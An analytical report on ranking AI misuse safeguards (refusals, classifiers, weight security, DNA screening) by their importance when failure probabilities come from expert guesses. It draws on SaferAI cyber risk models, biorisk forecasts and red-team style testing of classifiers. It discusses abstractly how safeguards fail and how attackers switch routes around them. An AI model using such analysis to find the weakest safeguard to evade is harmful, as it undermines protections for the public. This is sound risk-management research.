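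The value of information also depends on how close the options are in expected value. Straub and colleagues examined a proposed flood basin on the Danube with an expected net benefit of about €7 million. Learning the size of the indirect flood damage was worth up to €215,000. When they lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, the net benefit rose to nearly €28 million and the value of learning any single input fell to practically zero, although the Sobol indices did not change.

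### Beyond expected value

A manager might reasonably care about more than the expected risk removed, and one common reason is aversion to bad outcomes. This aversion does not affect the choice if there is only one possible accident and its size is fixed. As Borgonovo and Cillo note, anyone who prefers success to failure should then choose the option with the higher probability of success, which depends only on the mean.

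Risk aversion matters when the number of accidents can vary. Suppose 100 sites share the same unknown probabilities of X and Y. If the manager eliminates X, there is a 5% chance that Y's probability is above 0.1, which would mean more than ten expected accidents. If the manager eliminates Y, the chance that X's probability is above 0.1 is only about 0.03%. A manager who mainly fears many accidents has an even stronger reason to eliminate Y. But if even one accident would be intolerable, the manager should eliminate X, which is more likely than Y to happen at least once in 100 trials. Telling an analyst to be "risk-averse" is therefore too vague. It also doesn't determine how much to spend on data, because more risk aversion can raise or lower the value of information, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*.

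Another reason is distrust of the distribution. If Y's error factor is 30, eliminating Y removes about 0.0045 less expected risk than eliminating X. If it is 100, eliminating X removes 0.013 less than eliminating Y. A manager unsure which is right should eliminate Y if the chance that it is 100 is above about 26%. A manager unwilling to estimate that chance could compare the worst losses, 0.0045 from eliminating Y and 0.013 from eliminating X, and would also eliminate Y. The weakness of this argument is that it would favour any poorly understood event whose advocates could make an error factor of 100 sound plausible, which is a good reason to test Y before spending a large sum on it.

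Finally, the best choice depends on whether the manager can reverse it. If the manager can switch later at no cost, it makes sense to eliminate Y now and run the 100 trials anyway. If the money can be spent only once, waiting for the results may be better. Suppose the trials take one period, during which the manager eliminates neither event. Waiting then loses about 0.025 of expected risk reduction, and the results add about 0.008 in each later period. Waiting is therefore better only if the decision will matter for more than about four periods, including the one spent waiting.

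## Do rankings of AI safeguards built on expert guesses carry stable information?

Most AI safeguards have no long record of failures, so rankings of them have to start from expert guesses, which can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Errors that affect every safeguard alike cancel out in the ranking when the routes to harm have the same number of steps. A ranking's value therefore depends on how much of the experts' error is general optimism or pessimism and how much is specific to individual safeguards.

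No published fault tree of AI safeguards appears to report importance measures with their uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says AI risk modelling is at an early stage compared with older safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe scenarios or comparing their importance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers risks but not safeguards, and proposes a separate study of how well safeguards work. The closest existing studies are numerical models of how people might misuse AI.

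### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The most detailed of these models come from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, so its success probability is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, like the probability of a long cut set.

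Murray and colleagues estimated each factor without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability. They measured ability by the hardest task a system could complete on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. No data connect these tasks to real attacks, so the estimates had to come from experts. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. They assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range.

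The width of an expert's range did not reliably show how far that expert was from the others. If experts judged their own uncertainty well, those far from the group average should have given wider ranges. The correlation between width and distance averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering it. The combined distribution for total damage was so skewed that its mean lay above its 75th percentile. For a lognormal distribution, this happens only when the error factor exceeds about 9.

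The models rank factors that help attackers but leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities, because determined users could still get around the safeguards on even the leading systems. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gains such access. That would show how much the safeguards matter as a whole, but an analyst would still have to break the factor down into events like R, C, W and M to rank individual safeguards. The models also omit new defences that potential victims might adopt. Their "state of the art" dates from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks, so it describes systems more than a year old.

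Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider the results useful for "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization". This use assumes the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

### How the attribution scores work

To find which factor adds the most risk, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. The analyst switches the factors one at a time from their mean without AI to their mean with AI, and records how much each switch adds to the logarithm of total risk. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every possible order of switching.

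In these models the order of switching makes no difference. Total risk is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and switching a factor always adds

ln(mean with AI / mean without AI)

whatever the other factors are. Murray and colleagues then divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values to get a percentage. For example, suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and has smaller effects on the other factors:

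| Factor | Mean with AI ÷ mean without AI | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2.0 | 0.69 | 46% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 0.41 | 27% |
| Damage per attack | 1.25 | 0.22 | 15% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 0.18 | 12% |

The number of attackers ranks first, but the probability of success should rank first if the experts overestimated the mean number of attackers with AI by more than a third. Comparing two factors involves four uncertain means. If each had an independent error factor of 3, the pairwise probability for the top two factors would be only 0.59.

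The scores also depend on how wide the experts' ranges are. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution with a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the most likely value is 10 without AI, with limits of 1 and 100, and 12 with AI, with limits of 5 and 25. The most likely value rises by 20%, but the mean falls from 23.5 to 13, so the factor gets a negative score. This is again the difference between medians and means, and it makes AI look like a hindrance to the attacker.

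Something similar happened in several of the models. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell when attackers gained access to the AI of October 2025. Murray and colleagues say this is because the estimators expected AI tools to cause some friction for skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. A factor can therefore drop in the ranking because the estimator was more confident, even if AI helps the attacker just as much.

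No factor ranked first in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first. Among the attack steps, the largest gains came from running malicious code, causing the final damage and getting into the network, although getting into the network had a negative score in some scenarios. The scores are based only on mean values, so they do not show how likely any of these rankings is to reverse.

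Murray and colleagues also calculated Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much learning one factor's value would change the distribution of total damage. Fixing any one factor left much of the uncertainty in place, and they concluded that all four contribute similarly. That observation alone doesn't support the conclusion, because one factor could contribute far more than the others and still leave much of the uncertainty unexplained. The delta values also don't show whether the order of the attribution scores is stable.

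### Language models as simulated experts

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, and a panel of human experts takes weeks or months to assess one scenario, so human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario.

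The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Differences in the quantities compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, total damage would be lower by a factor of about 37.

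A difference in estimates that affects only some factors can also change their order. If human experts expect AI to triple the number of attackers and double the probability of success, the number of attackers ranks first. If the estimate for the number of attackers were 70% lower, it would be 0.9 times the baseline, and the probability of success would rank first. General pessimism that scaled both estimates equally would not change the order, but a tendency to give low values only for quantities can.

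The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five came from the same language model. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could complete a harder task, although the prompt told them it could complete all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model's estimates of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ones.

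Simulated experts might do better at estimating safeguard failures, since these are probabilities rather than quantities. But the estimates they closely matched came from nine people, who may themselves be wrong. People can also disagree more about rare failures, because one person can reasonably say 0.0002 and another 0.02.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts have estimated the effect of AI safeguards more directly for biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the annual probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

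The institute then asked about two kinds of safeguard. The first would require developers to keep the weights of the leading models private and add protections against jailbreaking. The second would legally require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about 90% of the increase.

The combined figure does not show which measure reduces risk more. Suppose either one alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%. Whichever was added first would then remove 0.75 percentage points, and the other would remove only 0.1. Ranking the measures would require an estimate for each one alone as well as for both together.

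Part of the ranking could come from the tree's structure rather than guesses. If an attacker needs both AI help and DNA from a company that has to screen, a screening failure belongs to every cut set, so it would have the highest possible FV whatever its probability. Private weights and protection against jailbreaking each block only one way of getting the AI help.

Individual forecasts varied far more than the medians suggest. In a later survey of 77 people by the same institute, the middle half of the forecasts for a similar outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). If the forecasts were lognormal, this 200-fold range would correspond to an error factor of about 640. This figure is rough because the forecasts extend much further below the median than above it.

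Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled epidemics caused by lone attackers. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) gave their own estimates for the model, and the uncertainty grew from one step to the next. The typical 90% range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people with the necessary skills, two for the annual probability of an epidemic and three for the expected deaths.

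The medians of the two groups were close to each other and to Righetti's own estimates. Individuals disagreed far more, and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. On one question, both groups split into two camps, so their medians may not represent anyone's view.

Experts can also agree on a typical outcome but disagree about how likely the worst ones are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. A ranking by mean harm depends heavily on that probability.

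*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, gives a rough order of causes for a major AI-driven harm event. Forecasters most commonly expected the cause to be AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI. But the most commonly mentioned cause may not contribute the most risk.

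### Forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

Few forecasts about AI misuse can be checked against results. Parry and colleagues report an exception, a set of forecasts about a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of each group that would complete all three tasks.

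| | Internet only | With language models | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from both success rates, but the ratio of their two medians was closest to the observed ratio. They overestimated both groups' success rates by large factors, and much of that error cancels in the ratio. Someone can therefore be the worst at estimating success rates and still compare two conditions relatively well.

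The trial gives much stronger evidence about the success rates than about which group did better. About five people succeeded in the internet group and about four in the language-model group. The 95% interval for the success rate with language models runs from about 1% to 13%, which excludes all three medians in the table. But the interval for the ratio of this rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which includes all three predicted ratios. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but they may have been right that language models helped.

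The order of the forecasters is also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than 75% of the samples.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The spread between their estimates narrowed substantially, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not be the only reason. The estimates could also have converged without becoming more accurate.

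### The four-safeguard example with an error factor of 100

An error factor of 100 for each safeguard is plausible given this much disagreement. If R and C each had an error factor of 100 and their errors were independent, the probability of harm through ordinary use would have an error factor of about 670, close to the rough figure of 640 for the outbreak forecasts.

The table applies the pairwise formula for lognormal inputs to the four-safeguard example. The assumed correlation of 0.8 means that someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard is usually too optimistic about the others.

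| Comparison | Independent guesses | Correlation of 0.8 between all four | Correlation of 0.8 only within each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and C above W and M on FV | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| C above W on Birnbaum | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| C above M on Birnbaum | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

With a correlation of 0.8 between all four, the developer can be nearly certain that C ranks above M and fairly confident about which route carries more risk. The order of C and W remains doubtful. The size of the risk is even less certain, because the probability of harm through ordinary use would have an error factor of about 6,000. So a panel can give useful information about the order of some safeguards even when it has almost no idea how large the risk is.

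The last column applies if a different team assesses each route. In that case, a team's general optimism no longer cancels out when the routes are compared. A developer who wants a ranking should therefore ask every expert about all the safeguards.

Averaging several experts helps if their remaining errors are independent. With the correlation of 0.8, averaging nine such experts would raise the probability that C ranks above W from 0.65 to 0.88. But experts read the same papers and hear about the same incidents. If half the variance of their safeguard-specific errors comes from errors they all share, averaging nine experts raises the probability only to 0.70, and adding more experts cannot raise it above 0.71.

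### Separating general optimism from specific views

A developer can estimate the correlation if each expert assesses every safeguard. Suppose four experts give these failure probabilities:

| Expert | R | C | W | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.00063 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 0.00063 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.000063 | 0.00002 | 0.0016 |

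The calculation uses logarithms to base 10, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten.

1. Take the logarithm of each estimate and subtract the panel's average for that safeguard. For R, the average corresponds to 0.01, so expert 1 is 1.5 above it.
2. Average each expert's four differences. This gives +1 for expert 1, 0 for experts 2 and 3, and −1 for expert 4. Expert 1 is generally pessimistic about safeguards by a factor of ten, and expert 4 is equally optimistic.
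3. Subtract each expert's average from that expert's differences. What remains is the expert's specific view of each safeguard. The squares of these remainders add up to 2.0, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 gives a variance of 0.22.
4. The variance of the four averages from step 2 is 0.67. Part of it comes from specific views that did not average out, so subtract 0.22 / 4. This leaves 0.61 for general optimism.
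5. The correlation is the general share of the variance, 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.22) = 0.73.

Four experts are too few for a precise estimate. A conventional 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.98.

The method finds only errors on which experts differ. It will miss the error if every expert is too optimistic about every safeguard by the same factor, but that error will cancel when the routes are equally long. It will also miss the error if every expert overestimates the same safeguard, and that could reverse the ranking. A high correlation is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake about one safeguard.

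#### Agreement on the order

A developer can also ignore the sizes of the estimates and check whether the experts agree on the order. Kendall's W, which has nothing to do with the event W, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. For m experts who rank n items without ties, it is

Kendall's W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

To find S, the analyst adds up the ranks each item received, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. Kendall's W is 1 if all the experts give the same order and 0 if every item has the same total.

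The four experts' estimates give these Birnbaum orders:

- Expert 1: C, W, R, M
- Expert 2: W, C, R, M
- Expert 3: C, R, W, M
- Expert 4: W, C, R, M.

The rank totals are 6 for C, 7 for W, 11 for R and 16 for M, so S is 62 and Kendall's W is 0.78, which suggests strong agreement. Much of that agreement comes from every expert ranking M last, and the experts are evenly split on which safeguard comes first. Without M, Kendall's W falls to 0.44.

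Kendall's W averages 1/m for random rankings by m experts, or 0.25 for four experts, so values from panels of different sizes are not directly comparable. The average Spearman coefficient between pairs of experts avoids this problem because random rankings average 0 for a panel of any size. It equals (m × Kendall's W − 1) / (m − 1), which is 0.70 here. In the first round of the ASSURANCE project, the six teams' average coefficient of 0.62 corresponds to a Kendall's W of about 0.68.

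The four experts agree completely on FV. They all put R and C above W and M, but by factors ranging from 2 to 200. Their estimates of total risk differ by a factor of more than 60,000.

### The cases for and against

SaferAI makes the most developed case for using guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk model can show where a safeguard would block an entire route to harm, and that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no rise, analysts can look for the wrong input, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. The cyber report adds that experts who see specific numbers can identify exactly where they disagree. It also notes that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods.

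A ranking built on expert guesses is most likely to be stable when one panel assesses all the safeguards and the gaps between them are large. The developer in the four-safeguard example could reasonably use such a panel to put M last on Birnbaum importance, but not to choose between C and W.

Brown and Cox (2011), whom Righetti cites, make a more fundamental objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Unlike a pump, an attacker can study the defences before deciding what to do. That decision depends on what the attacker knows, which may differ from what the defender's experts know, so even well-calibrated experts can give a misleading ranking.

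In the four-safeguard example, a perfect classifier cuts total risk by a factor of 21 if the other probabilities stay fixed. But if attackers who can no longer misuse the model turn to theft, making that route twenty times more probable, total risk falls by only 5%. Perfect theft defences would also cut total risk by 5% if attackers did not change their behaviour. The large gap between the two improvements therefore disappears, even though every original estimate was correct.

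Jackson and colleagues, including Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, also consider classical risk assessment a poor fit for language models, because it assumes that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance and these models can fail in ways that hide the error. A ranking leaves out any failure route that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues want to adapt the classical methods rather than abandon them.

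Brown and Cox's objection is the more serious one for safeguards against deliberate misuse, because better estimates of the current probabilities would not resolve it. An analyst can partly address it by recalculating the ranking on the assumption that attackers switch to the weakest remaining route. If a safeguard stays near the top under several assumptions about how attackers respond, the developer has more reason to invest in it than the original ranking alone gives.

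### What measured failure rates would change

Some safeguards are easy to test. If testers send 10,000 harmful requests to the classifier and it misses 20, a 95% interval for its failure probability is about 0.0012 to 0.0031. That interval is far narrower than the range around a guess with an error factor of 100.

Testing the easiest safeguards may make the ranking only slightly more certain. Suppose the developer measures R and C exactly and finds the expected values, but still has only independent guesses with error factors of 100 for W and M. The probability that R and C rank above W and M on FV rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and the probability that C ranks above W on Birnbaum rises from 0.57 to 0.60. Measuring R and M exactly would settle the order of C and W on Birnbaum, because the Birnbaum values of C and W depend only on R and M.

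Replacing only some of the guesses with measurements can also make a correct ranking wrong. Suppose the experts were too pessimistic about all four safeguards by a factor of ten. Tests show that R is 0.001 and C is 0.0002, so the route through ordinary use has a probability of 0.0000002. If the developer keeps the old guesses for W and M, the theft route is still estimated at 0.000001 and now ranks first. Its true probability is 0.00000001, so the original ranking was correct. A developer who finds that experts misjudged the tested safeguards should also adjust the experts' estimates for the untested ones, to the extent that the errors are correlated.

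To learn whether the same requests defeat both R and C, the developer has to send each request through both safeguards, because separate tests give only each safeguard's own failure rate. If the failures were independent, about two requests in 100,000 would get past both. If 50 did, the route would be 25 times more probable than the product of the two failure rates.

Even good tests cover only the attacks that the testers tried. Real attackers may find better methods, and a new version of the model may fail in different ways. The laboratory trial is also limited because it measured a skill, which is only one step towards an outbreak. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which language models made beginners five times more likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk only about doubled.

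Tests of safeguards also do not measure how many people will try to cause harm. Righetti expects this number to be harder to narrow down than his model's other inputs, and his 90% range for biology PhDs with laboratory training spans a factor of 100. An error in the number of attackers would not change the order of the misuse routes, but it could reverse the order of misuse and theft, because the people who would ask a model for help are not necessarily those who could steal it.
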